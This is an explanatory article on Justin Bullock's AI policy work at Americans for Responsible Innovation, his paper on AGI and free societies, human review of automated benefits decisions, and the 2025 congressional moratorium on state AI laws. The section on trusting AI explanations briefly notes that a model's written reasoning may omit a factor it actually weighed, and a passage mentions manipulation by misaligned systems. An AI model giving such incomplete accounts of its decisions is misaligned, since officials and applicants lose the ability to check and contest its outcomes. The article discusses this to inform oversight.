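# Justin B. Bullock's policy advocacy at Americans for Responsible Innovation

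## Bullock's role at ARI and the dispute over who should regulate AI

Justin B. Bullock is a scholar of public administration and vice president of policy at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that lobbies for rules on artificial intelligence. Before joining ARI, he was a university researcher who studied how computers affect government agencies. ARI works more directly on legislation, and since 2025 much of that legislation has concerned whether Congress or the states should write the rules for AI companies. ARI has taken public positions on several of these bills. Bullock's own published statements are far fewer and mostly concern a different subject, the effect of very capable AI on democratic government.

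### Bullock's posts and earlier research

In late November 2026, ARI's *Team* page still listed Bullock as vice president of policy. It also listed him as a non-resident senior fellow at the Global Governance Institute, a think tank, and as a lecturer at Texas A&M University.

The date Bullock joined ARI is less certain. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. It lists Bullock's affiliations as Texas A&M, the Global Governance Institute and the research group Convergence Analysis, but not ARI. Yet in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, a post on ARI's website, Bullock said the paper came out "this month", which dates the post to about March 2025. ARI's index of the series fits that date, since the next post concerns documents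 that OpenAI released in April 2025. Bullock was therefore writing for ARI by roughly that spring. The vice presidency may have begun earlier, since academic papers often list the affiliations their authors held at the time of writing, or later, since Bullock could have written the post as a guest.

Bullock earned a doctorate in public administration and policy at the University of Georgia in 2014, according to an older profile at the IBM Center for The Business of Government, and then taught at Texas A&M's Bush School of Government and Public Service. Bullock received tenure there before moving to an affiliate post at the University of Washington, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Justin Bullock*. Humanist Perspectives' *Dr. Justin B. Bullock* also lists the lead editorship of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, a research fellowship at the Sentience Institute and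 two books of speculative fiction about AI.

Bullock's research dealt with administrative discretion, which is officials' freedom to use their own judgment. A caseworker exercises discretion when deciding whether a late application for benefits had a good excuse, and software that takes over the decision changes both the caseworker's job and the agency. Bullock's 2019 article "Artificial Intelligence, Discretion, and Bureaucracy" appeared in *The American Review of Public Administration*. Later work on AI in the public sector, such as *Artificial intelligence in government* (2022), cites it.

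### ARI's founding, money and lobbying

Brad Carson and Eric Gastfriend founded ARI in late 2023. Carson, its president, is a former congressman and Under Secretary of the Army who later ran the University of Tulsa. Gastfriend, the executive director, previously led a digital health company. They announced the group publicly on March 6, 2024. *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024) describes its mission as helping U.S. policymakers build a framework for fast-moving technologies that protects the public "while continuing to foster innovation". The announcement lists three areas of work: harms that AI already causes, such as algorithmic bias; national security, including export controls; and emerging risks from more capable systems.

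Axios reported in *New approach to regulating AI* (2024) that ARI argued lawmakers could adapt rules that already work in finance, cybersecurity and nuclear energy, without having to invent AI regulation from scratch. ARI was responding to a common complaint from Silicon Valley that Washington does not understand the technology well enough to regulate it.

ARI is a 501(c)(4) organization, a type of tax-exempt nonprofit that may lobby far more freely than a charity but whose donors cannot deduct their gifts. In *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, its account of itself, ARI pledges to take no money from for-profit corporations or from entities outside the United States. It lists Inclusive Abundance Action, Omidyar Network, Coefficient Giving and individual donors among its supporters. ARI's two founders, Carson and Gastfriend, are among those donors and also run the group, so its claim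 to be "run fully independently of our donors" cannot be literally true. The pledge to refuse corporate money matters more, because ARI wants Congress to regulate AI companies.

ARI lobbies in the strict legal sense, through both outside firms and its own employees. In early 2024 it hired outside lobbyists with backgrounds in both parties. Those listed in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* include former chiefs of staff to Senator Joe Manchin, then a Democrat, and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican. Another firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies, registered separately with the Clerk of the House of Representatives to lobby for ARI. ProPublica lists Doug Calidas, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, as an in-house lobbyist. ARI's entry in the U.S. Senate's lobbying database was updated in July 2026.

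ARI's budget limits its advocacy. *AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION LTD*, an entry on Lucido Data, a site that aggregates figures on nonprofits, lists revenue of $502,000 in 2023 and $5.2 million in 2024. These figures may be unreliable, because the same entry lists ARI's expenses as zero in a year when it was paying lobbyists. If the revenue and asset figures are right, ARI spent about $2 million in total in 2024. Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, spent nearly that much on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Axios's *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The years differ and ARI has grown since 2024, so the comparison gives only a rough sense of scale.

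ARI now also has a political action committee, a separate fund for election spending. Gastfriend's name is on the report the committee filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC, 2026) before a New York election that June.

### Who does what at ARI

The staff list separates policy from government affairs. Bullock is one of several senior people on the policy side. Morgan Plummer is vice president of policy design and delivery, Brandie Nonnecke is senior policy director, and below them are other directors and a group of analysts. The policy staff write ARI's research. In August 2026, for instance, Plummer and the analysts Allie Maloney and Jessica Maksimov each signed a piece that ARI featured on its home page, *AI Policy Advocacy in the Public Interest*.

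Government affairs staff deal with Congress and the executive branch. Calidas leads them as senior vice president, and several colleagues also previously worked in Congress. Satya Thallam, a former official at the White House Office of Management and Budget, held the same title early on. Gastfriend (2024), in *Former OMB Senior Official Joins New AI Policy Advocacy Organization*, tied that hire to ARI's plan to expand its "engagement efforts with U.S. policymakers".

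Carson usually speaks for ARI when it responds publicly to a bill. ARI's *Tax Bill Preempting State AI Laws Passes House* quotes Carson on the House's 2025 vote to block state AI laws, and its *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* quotes Carson on the FRONTIER Act, a bill from two members of Congress on oversight of the most advanced AI developers. One exception is ARI's *GOP State Lawmakers Push Back on AI Law Moratorium*, in which Thallam, by then a senior adviser, spoke for the group.

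ARI's outside advisers include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Samuel Hammond, Bullock's co-author on the 2025 paper. ARI says that the advisers have no authority over its decisions and that having them as advisers does not mean it shares their opinions.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The U.S. Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can override state rules on any subject where it has the power to legislate. If a state required AI developers to report serious safety incidents within three days, and Congress then barred states from regulating how developers report incidents, the state's law might stay on the books, but the state could no longer enforce it.

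Developers' obligations after that depend on what Congress enacts in its place. If Congress sets a fifteen-day national deadline as a federal floor, meaning that states may set stricter rules, the three-day rule still applies. If the deadline is a federal ceiling, meaning that states may not set stricter rules, developers have fifteen days everywhere. Congress could also block the state rule and enact no deadline at all. Carson objected that the moratorium, the 2025 proposal to stop states from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years, came close to this because it would remove state protections without "any substantial safeguards" at the federal level.

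A ceiling is appealing because a developer offers the same model in every state, and one rule costs less to follow than fifty. But if Congress picks a weak standard, or one that becomes outdated, no state can make up for it. How much this matters depends largely on how soon one expects Congress to return to the subject.

In *Our Priorities*, its list of policy recommendations, ARI opposes preemption "until and unless strong federal guardrails provide adequate safeguards". That sentence does not define "adequate", which leaves ARI considerable room to negotiate. Taken at its word, ARI would drop its opposition if the federal protections were good enough, and its disputes with the sponsors of federal bills are largely about whether a given bill meets that condition. The same list calls on Congress to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the Commerce Department,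 and to write it into law, so ARI plainly wants a larger federal role. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal framework, the Great American AI Act. Carson argued that it would turn the existing floor into "a federal ceiling". ARI's head of communications, MacKenzie, issued Carson's statement in *Reps Trahan Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*.

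In September 2026, ARI announced a state-level advocacy program, which Route Fifty covered in *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026). A dozen new staff, organized in regional teams, will cover all fifty states, according to Rocco's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Launches State-Level AI Advocacy Initiative*. The program makes most sense if states keep the power to legislate on AI, so ARI now has an institutional stake in who regulates AI as well as a view on it.

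Many of the federal proposals deal with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model at the frontier this year will probably have fallen behind within a year or two, so a statute needs some test for deciding which developers it covers. The case for a single national standard is probably strongest for frontier models, because only a handful of companies build them and the gravest risks, such as help with a cyberattack, cross state borders. The case is weaker for rules on, say, how a landlord may use software to screen tenants. A broad preemption clause can override both kinds of state law, so its wording matters as much as the strength of the federal rules that come with it.

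### What carries Bullock's name

The known public record under Bullock's name is short, and most of it dates from before the ARI job or from its beginning. Apart from academic work, it includes an article in Humanist Perspectives and an interview on a technology podcast, Age of AI's *AI Governance with Justin Bullock*, both from Bullock's time at Convergence Analysis. The one known signed post from the ARI period appeared in Policy Bytes, ARI's series of short commentaries. No testimony to Congress, newspaper op-ed or press quotation from those years is known so far.

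| Date | Work | Bullock's part |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | "Artificial Intelligence, Discretion, and Bureaucracy", journal article | Sole author |
| Convergence Analysis period | "AI's Moment is Here. Let's Get it Right.", article in Humanist Perspectives | Author |
| Convergence Analysis period | Interview on Age of AI | Guest |
| March 2025 | *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, paper by Bullock and colleagues | Co-author |
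| About March 2025 | *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Policy Bytes post by Bullock | Sole author |

Bullock's signed texts are the best evidence of his views, although outsiders cannot tell which author pressed for which claim in a co-written paper. ARI's press statements are evidence of ARI's positions. As vice president of policy, Bullock very likely helped shape some of those positions, but the extent of his influence is unknown, and he may not agree with all of them. This distinction matters most for preemption. Bullock's Policy Bytes post urges governments "from city councils to Congress" to prepare for AGI but takes no side on whether federal law should displace state law.

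Justin Bullock shares a surname with Charlie Bullock, which adds to the risk of confusion. Charlie Bullock is a lawyer whose research covers the preemption of state AI laws, and is senior policy director for U.S. law and policy at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, *Charlie Bullock*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because of its preemption clause. Justin Bullock had no part in that article.

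## Early 2025: Bullock's argument about AGI and democratic government

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* is Bullock's fullest signed account of how AI could change government. He wrote the forty-page paper with Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Seb Krier of the AI developer DeepMind. They posted it on February 14, 2025, and revised it on March 13. They argue that free societies depend on a rough balance between the power of government and that of everyone else, and that AGI could upset this balance in either direction. Within weeks, Bullock turned the argument into advice for lawmakers in the Policy Bytes post for ARI. In both texts, "the state" means government in general, not a U.S. state.

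### The narrow corridor

The framework comes from *The Narrow Corridor*, a 2019 book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They plot the power of society against the power of the state on a graph. Society's power is people's ability to organize, for instance through protests, unions and elections. They call a state that far outweighs society a "despotic Leviathan", and one too weak to keep order or provide basic services an "absent Leviathan". Liberty lasts only in the narrow corridor between the two.

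A country stays in the corridor only if both sides keep growing. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, which MIT News traces to the race in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*. For example, when a government starts to collect income tax, it gains money and records on every citizen. Citizens keep pace if they gain courts that hear tax appeals and a legislature that controls the spending.

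Bullock and his two co-authors give several reasons why the corridor is narrow. Governments and social groups both keep trying to gain power. The right balance differs between countries, so institutions do not transfer easily. New technology can also shift the balance from outside. Factory work, for instance, made mass protest easier to organize and harder to suppress, and democracies responded with social security and collective bargaining. Bullock and his co-authors expect AGI to be another such shock, possibly a larger one.

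### Surveillance on one side, lost authority on the other

Bullock and colleagues argue that the path to the despotic Leviathan begins with monitoring. A state can regulate only what it can measure, and AGI would make measurement easier. Police now mostly look through camera footage after someone reports a crime, whereas an AI model could watch every feed all the time. Bullock and colleagues worry that this would lead to "perfect enforcement", in which the government punishes even trivial offenses every time. They point to a 2022 recall of Tesla's self-driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll through stop signs at empty intersections. Police usually tolerate this in people, but software made every instance visible to the regulator. They also see one benefit in automated enforcement, which would expose bad laws that people put up with only because officials apply them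 leniently.

More recent work supports the claim about cost. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI dramatically reduces the money and labor that mass surveillance requires, and surveillance infrastructure is also expanding in countries without a history of authoritarian rule. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could make a government less responsive to its citizens without anyone setting out to build a police state. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives citizens leverage. If AI does most of the work and AI profits supply most of the tax revenue, that leverage shrinks, much as it does in states that depend on oil revenue.

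The absent Leviathan would arise if private actors adopted AGI faster than governments did. Criminals could use it to create false identities or financial structures too complex for investigators to follow. Even lawful activity could overwhelm regulators if billions of AI agents acted for their users at once. Bullock and colleagues call the resulting contest a "legibility arms race". Legibility is the political scientist James C. Scott's term for how visible a society is to its government.

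### A benefits decision at three levels

Bullock and his coauthors argue that AGI would change government at three levels. Automated judgment would change the work of individual officials, centralized systems would change organizations, and new ways of collecting public opinion would change the democratic process.

In earlier research with colleagues, Bullock argued that software should decide alone only where a task is clear, repetitive and simple. If an applicant filed nine days late after a hospital stay, for example, software could check the date, but a caseworker would judge whether the excuse was good. AGI would remove the reason for this division because, by definition, it could judge the excuse about as well as a person, and probably at lower cost. Bullock and colleagues conclude that good governance "would essentially demand widespread automation" of such tasks.

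They think automation could also be fairer. Their example is the tax agency's software for auditing claims to the Earned Income Tax Credit, which goes to low-paid workers. The software targets these claims because the returns are simple enough for fixed rules, which is partly why recipients, particularly Black single mothers, face so many audits. A more capable system could consider context and also handle the complicated returns of the rich. Evidence from benefits offices is much more modest so far. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which chatbots, when accurate, helped caseworkers answer factual questions, a much simpler task than judging whether an excuse is valid.

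If the AI system wrongly refuses the application, it is hard to say who should be held accountable. An agency can discipline a caseworker but cannot punish a model in the same sense. If many agencies use the same model, one flaw can also cause the same wrong refusal at all of them.

At the organizational level, the agency no longer needs a caseworker for each file, and discretion moves to the few people who configure the system. Scholars call this a system-level bureaucracy. If those people narrow the definition of a good excuse, the change applies to every applicant the next day. Bullock and colleagues consider two designs: a single vast system that copies itself as needed, and a traditional agency whose separate posts are filled by AI agents. Separate posts might preserve some internal checks, though probably not if every agent runs on the same model. Bullock and colleagues suggest that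 centralized control may be the most important danger at this level.

Centralization also makes mistakes harder to see from outside. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that as a government gets better at digital administration, its public record reveals less about hidden risks, because an agency that solves problems looks the same as one that conceals them. A fall in benefit appeals, for example, could mean either that the AI system decides well or that applicants no longer understand what they can appeal.

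In a democracy, voters choose the legislature that sets rules such as benefit deadlines. Bullock and his co-authors imagine "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that would express their views on questions they have no time to study. If a twin represented its owner accurately 99 percent of the time, they think it reasonable to use it as a proxy. But the remaining one percent could fall on questions where a person's circumstances have changed, such as benefit deadlines after a first serious illness. Bullock and his co-authors themselves worry about the accuracy of such simulations, manipulation by misaligned systems, and the loss of dignity when people hand their political participation to a machine.

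### The advice to lawmakers

Bullock's post for ARI reduces the paper's proposals to three. Governments should adopt technical safeguards, including privacy-enhancing technologies and standards that let people audit and understand any automated decision. One such technology might confirm that an applicant earns less than the income limit without showing the agency a payslip. Governments should also keep people in charge of important decisions. An algorithm's recommendation would go, with an explanation, to an official "who must formally approve high-stakes outcomes". Finally, governments should plan ahead through scenario exercises, stress tests of institutions and red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its failures.

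The post leaves out digital twins and calls for human approval more firmly than the paper does. The paper recommends "hybrid" structures that combine people and AI, and predicts that many civil servants will eventually supervise fleets of AI agents.

Like the post, the paper takes no position on whether federal or state governments should have authority over AI. It calls for experiments "from local sandboxes to international norm-setting", but this concerns where governments might try out new arrangements, not whose law should prevail. Both texts are mainly about how governments use AI, with little on oversight duties for AI developers.

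### Does human review work?

Human review can be justified even if people are no more accurate than the machine, because an official who signs a refusal can explain it to the applicant, defend it in court and lose the job over it. Bullock and colleagues similarly note that people have expected officials to weigh moral considerations and take personal responsibility. They need this argument because they also expect AGI to do better work than officials. If it does, an official who overrules the system to correct it will often introduce an error.

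In experiments, human review has a poor record of catching errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Green and Chen, who gave participants pretrial case files with and without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in those decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, persists with newer AI tools. In one experiment it covers, the 2,784 participants corrected the AI's mistakes less often when a correction took extra effort. Green told the Financial Times that reviewers often have many cases and little time, and that people are bad at the predictions they are supposed to check (Hindi, 2025).

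Other results are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task, while the other four all used experts doing work that matched their jobs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found West Point cadets less prone to the bias than the general public. Caseworkers are more like these experts than the online participants, so the laboratory results probably overstate the problem for experienced staff with enough time.

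An experienced caseworker can spot a mistake in work that he or she could have done, but may not be able to follow an AI analysis that draws on thousands of records. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI decisions in government may become too complex for meaningful human review, and that any review may itself depend on more AI. Bullock and colleagues concede much of this, writing that even with robust oversight, agents that work at speeds beyond human comprehension could fail in ways that become apparent only after serious damage. They expect people to move into verifying AI output, and they mention advanced auditing tools as a speculative benefit of AGI, but they do not explain how an official would verify something that he or she could not have produced.

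Speed is a problem even when each case is simple. If a system decides 10,000 applications a day and a proper check takes fifteen minutes, reviewing them all would take more than 300 officials. Reviewing a random sample of 200 would take six or seven. If the system were wrong in 5 percent of cases, about ten of the sampled files would contain an error, enough for alert reviewers to notice a pattern. But sampling would not help applicants outside the sample, so it cannot replace individual approval where a mistake would be very serious.

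Those applicants need some way to contest the decision themselves. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that the central question is both whether the official exercises sound judgment and whether the person affected can understand and challenge the result. In the benefits case, the applicant knows about the hospital stay, but the reviewer may not. In his post, Bullock proposes official approval and audits but leaves out appeals.

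Federal policy already goes further on this point. In April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, told agencies to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. According to the National Law Review, these include human oversight, testing before use, appeals for the people affected, and a duty to stop using systems that do not comply. FedScoop, a government technology news outlet, asked 28 agencies about the April 3, 2026 deadline. Some had met it, others had reclassified their systems or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed it entirely. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) warns that US policymakers are making human review their default safeguard without enough scrutiny.

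### Can officials trust the explanations?

Under Bullock's proposal, the official relies on the system's own explanation. Bullock and colleagues express more doubt about such explanations in the paper than appears in the post. They discuss mechanistic interpretability, which means trying to identify the parts of a neural network that drive a given output, and chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They describe interpretability as being at an early stage, especially for larger models, and say that researchers are still studying how faithfully written reasoning reflects what the model does.

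This matters more for some errors than for others. If the system refuses the late application because "no hospital record is on file", the official can check the file. But if the system gave weight to the applicant's neighborhood, that factor may be missing from the written explanation. An agency could test for that kind of bias without relying on the explanation by submitting pairs of files that differ only in the address.

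The Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* sets a stricter standard than formal approval. Under this guidance, AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. The official's own review then justifies the decision, so it matters less whether the AI's explanation is faithful. But such a review takes far longer than a signature, which brings back the problem of volume.

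### Planning for AGI

Anticipatory planning is the cheapest of the three recommendations and the hardest to evaluate. Some of this planning has begun. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) reports on a forum that the group held with the Future of Life Institute in the U.S. Capitol in September 2025, and lists policy options. Bullock's exercises would be more specific. For example, a benefits agency might rehearse a week in which its AI system wrongly refuses a tenth of all claims, to find out whether it still has enough trained staff to take over.

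Such a rehearsal can expose a missing backup plan, but it cannot show a government what a good long-term arrangement looks like. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, says in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that no one has yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI.

### Predictions or labels

If AGI can push a country out of the corridor on either side, almost any bad outcome will seem to confirm the framework. Acemoglu and Robinson's own theory is easier to disprove. Their *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (2022) presents a formal model in which society and the elites who control the state compete by building up their capacities. Further capacity becomes easier to build once a side has passed a threshold, so small early differences can lead to very different results. The model yields "several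 falsifiable predictions". One is that states end up most capable where the two sides are evenly matched. Another is that if two countries with equally strong societies undergo the same shock in favor of the state, the one whose state was stronger beforehand is more likely to become despotic.

Applied to AGI, this would mean that the same surveillance system might help a weak government build a working tax office but push a strong one into despotism. Bullock and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They give no country's starting position and no measure of when it would leave the corridor. They do make one conditional claim that researchers could in principle test, which is that the state will lose authority if AGI spreads faster among private actors than within government. Otherwise, they mostly use the corridor to label dangers that they argue for on other grounds.

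Measurement is a further obstacle. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had AI models score twelve countries decade by decade. Most fell where the book's categories would put them, with Zambia the exception. Songhori then compared the scores with V-Dem, an index built from expert ratings. Changes in society's power matched the index moderately well for some countries, but changes in state power showed almost no correlation for most. Songhori attributes this to V-Dem's measure of state power, which covers only control over territory and barely changes in established states. The state power scores, which AI surveillance would affect most directly, still have weaker empirical support.

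The two axes may also be too coarse. Dixit (2021), in *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, praises the book but argues that Acemoglu and Robinson should break up the categories "state" and "society" and deal with counterexamples. Liberal Currents' *A Fraught and Narrow Corridor for Liberty* faults them for giving too little weight to conflict between factions, which can destroy liberty even while the state's capacity stays the same. AGI makes both objections more pressing. A government could monitor every benefit claimant while losing track of what the largest companies do with their AI agents. A single score for state power would average the two and might place that country safely inside the corridor.

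## 2025: The attempts to stop states from regulating AI

About two months after Bullock's post for ARI, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The Senate removed this moratorium in July 2025. House Republican leaders then tried to add preemption of state AI laws to a defense bill, and in December President Trump signed an executive order against such laws. Bullock has no known statement on the moratorium. ARI's position appears in its press releases and in papers by two of Bullock's colleagues, Iskandar Haykel and Brandie Nonnecke.

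### The House moratorium

The moratorium was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the Republican tax and spending bill. Section 43201 gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with AI. It also barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

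The definitions were broad. AGORA's copy of the text, *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), defines an automated decision system as any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. A simple statistical formula that ranks rental applicants might have qualified.

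The bill exempted laws that make AI easier to deploy and provisions that carry criminal penalties. It also had language to protect general laws that treat AI like any other technology with the same function. But it joined this condition to the one about deployment with "and", so on a literal reading a general law was safe only if its main purpose was also to help AI deployment. Supporters and opponents read the exemption more broadly, and a court probably would have too, since the literal reading gives the language on general laws almost no effect.

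The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The exemption for criminal penalties was a late addition.

### Broadband money and the Senate vote

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority. The Byrd rule excludes provisions from these bills if they have no budget effect or only an incidental one. A plain ban on state AI laws would probably have failed that test, so Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal money. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) describes the first version, released on June 5. That version added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet networks, and required states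 to pause their AI rules to be eligible. On June 25 the committee renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and tied it more closely to the money. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, those changes satisfied the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule.

Senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. Cruz's office said the condition applied only to states that chose to take some of the new $500 million. Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, argued that it covered BEAD's entire $42.45 billion. She gave Utah as an example in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. The federal government had already committed $317 million to Utah, but the state had not yet committed it to the companies that would build the networks. On her reading, Utah could not commit that money until it certified that it would not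 enforce its AI laws, even if it wanted none of the new money.

In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025), Arnold and Charlie Bullock, the lawyer at LawAI, thought a court would most likely agree with Cantwell. They also thought the text probably let companies sue to block a state's AI law. Even on Cruz's reading, more than $500 million was at stake, because a state that took any of the new money and then enforced an AI law could have lost its earlier funding too (Broadband Breakfast, *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*, 2025).

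In the last days of June, Cruz negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium. It cut the pause to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's names, images and likenesses, as long as they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn backed out on June 30 and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early the next morning. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

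Senators were less opposed to the idea than the margin suggests. Cruz voted for removal after the deal collapsed, and said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, said that hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive.

ARI helped organize the opposition. MacKenzie's *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* credits it with helping to assemble a coalition of more than 130 advocacy groups, a letter from 260 state legislators and over 25,000 voter petitions. The letter had 130 Republican and 129 Democratic signers, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. This balance probably mattered more than the total, since Republicans controlled the Senate. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys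 general also objected, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. ARI's own influence on the result is therefore hard to isolate.

### Which state laws were at risk?

On June 6, the day after Cruz released the first Senate version, ARI published *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a study of the state laws that the two proposals threatened. Its only named author is Haykel, a senior policy analyst, and it does not credit Bullock. The study rates how likely the moratorium was to void each of sixteen enacted laws from five policy areas.

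| Policy area | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection and algorithmic interaction | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Government use of AI | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Children's online safety | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Transparency and accountability of developers and deployers | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Harms from generative AI | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The laws most at risk apply explicitly to AI. They include the Colorado AI Act, which requires developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination, and an Illinois law on AI in video job interviews. The two safest laws govern how state agencies in California and New Hampshire use AI, which Haykel did not consider regulation of interstate commerce.

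Haykel reached each rating by comparing a law with the moratorium's wording. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, for example, prohibits AI-generated content that uses a person's name, image or voice without permission. A voice-cloning program fits the moratorium's definition of an AI model, and companies sell such programs across state lines. The act restricts how people may use them, so it appears to regulate AI.

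It is still unclear whether the exception for general laws applies. Tennessee could argue that it does because the act only closes a loophole in an older statute, which covers the commercial use of a person's identity through any technology. A court might agree if it considered the whole statute, but would probably see a rule about AI if it considered only the 2024 amendment. Haykel thought the courts would have to settle this and that Tennessee might lose the act.

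Fourteen of the sixteen laws were at some risk, but Haykel chose them as case studies, so the proportion is weak evidence about state laws in general. The middle rating also covers very different cases, including New York's limits on addictive social media feeds for minors, which Haykel did not think the sponsors meant to affect. The study's most convincing point is that the definitions were broad enough to give companies a plausible argument against laws that have little to do with modern AI.

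### The case for preemption and ARI's replies

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made one of the more detailed cases for the moratorium in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025). They begin with compliance costs. Legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. Frazier and Thierer cite two pending bills in New York and Illinois, each with its own reporting requirements and outside audits. They argue that such costs add up quickly for startups and smaller labs.

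Haykel largely concedes this in ARI's study, accepting that preemption could spare small firms high compliance costs and make the law clearer for everyone. Like Carson, Haykel objected mainly to the lack of federal protections. The concession is sensible, but the size of the saving is unclear. Companies have to comply only with bills that become law, and Frazier and Thierer do not estimate what that costs. The second law would add little if New York and Illinois accepted the same audit, but a developer might have to pay for nearly everything twice if they required different tests.

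Preemption's supporters also worry that one large state could set the rules for everyone, though voters elsewhere would have no say over them. An article in Lawfare argues that developers cannot train a separate model for each state, so they would apply California's training requirements everywhere to keep their California users. In testimony to the House, Frazier warned that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall AI development.

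Carson answered that Congress could debate preempting "a targeted set of state AI laws" if it also passed a federal framework. His reply is reasonable because the argument about training supports a much narrower measure than the moratorium. Of Haykel's sixteen laws, only California's AB 2013 deals directly with training, and it requires developers to publish information about their data but doesn't regulate how they train. Most of the others govern particular uses. For example, an employer can follow the Illinois interview law in Illinois without applying it in other states.

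Frazier and Thierer argue that the Constitution makes Congress responsible for keeping interstate commerce free of conflicting state rules. They cite laws on aviation, banking and medicines, and point out that Congress sometimes removed state rules without writing new ones. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 barred state rules that would keep a company from offering telecommunications services, and a 1998 law blocked certain taxes on the internet.

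ARI did not dispute that Congress has this power. It objected to removing state rules without a replacement, and the historical examples partly support that objection. Federal regulators already set standards for banks and medicines. The two internet-era laws are closer precedents, but narrower. The 1996 provision blocked state rules that shut companies out of a market, while the moratorium would have blocked nearly any rule specific to AI.

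Frazier and Thierer deny that the moratorium would have left a gap, because laws on fraud, civil rights and defective products would still have applied to AI. Haykel predicted a "regulatory vacuum". Both overstate their case. If an AI lender had rejected someone because of race, that person could still have sued under a general discrimination law. But they might never have learned that software made the decision, because disclosure rules were among the laws most at risk.

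States would also have found it hard to write new laws that avoided the ban. Frazier and Thierer suggest that a state worried about biased lending could strengthen its discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems" rather than single out AI. But the moratorium also covered automated decision systems, so such a law might still have been unenforceable. A safer law would have applied the same standard to every lending decision, including those people make without automated systems.

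### State laws and public interest in AI

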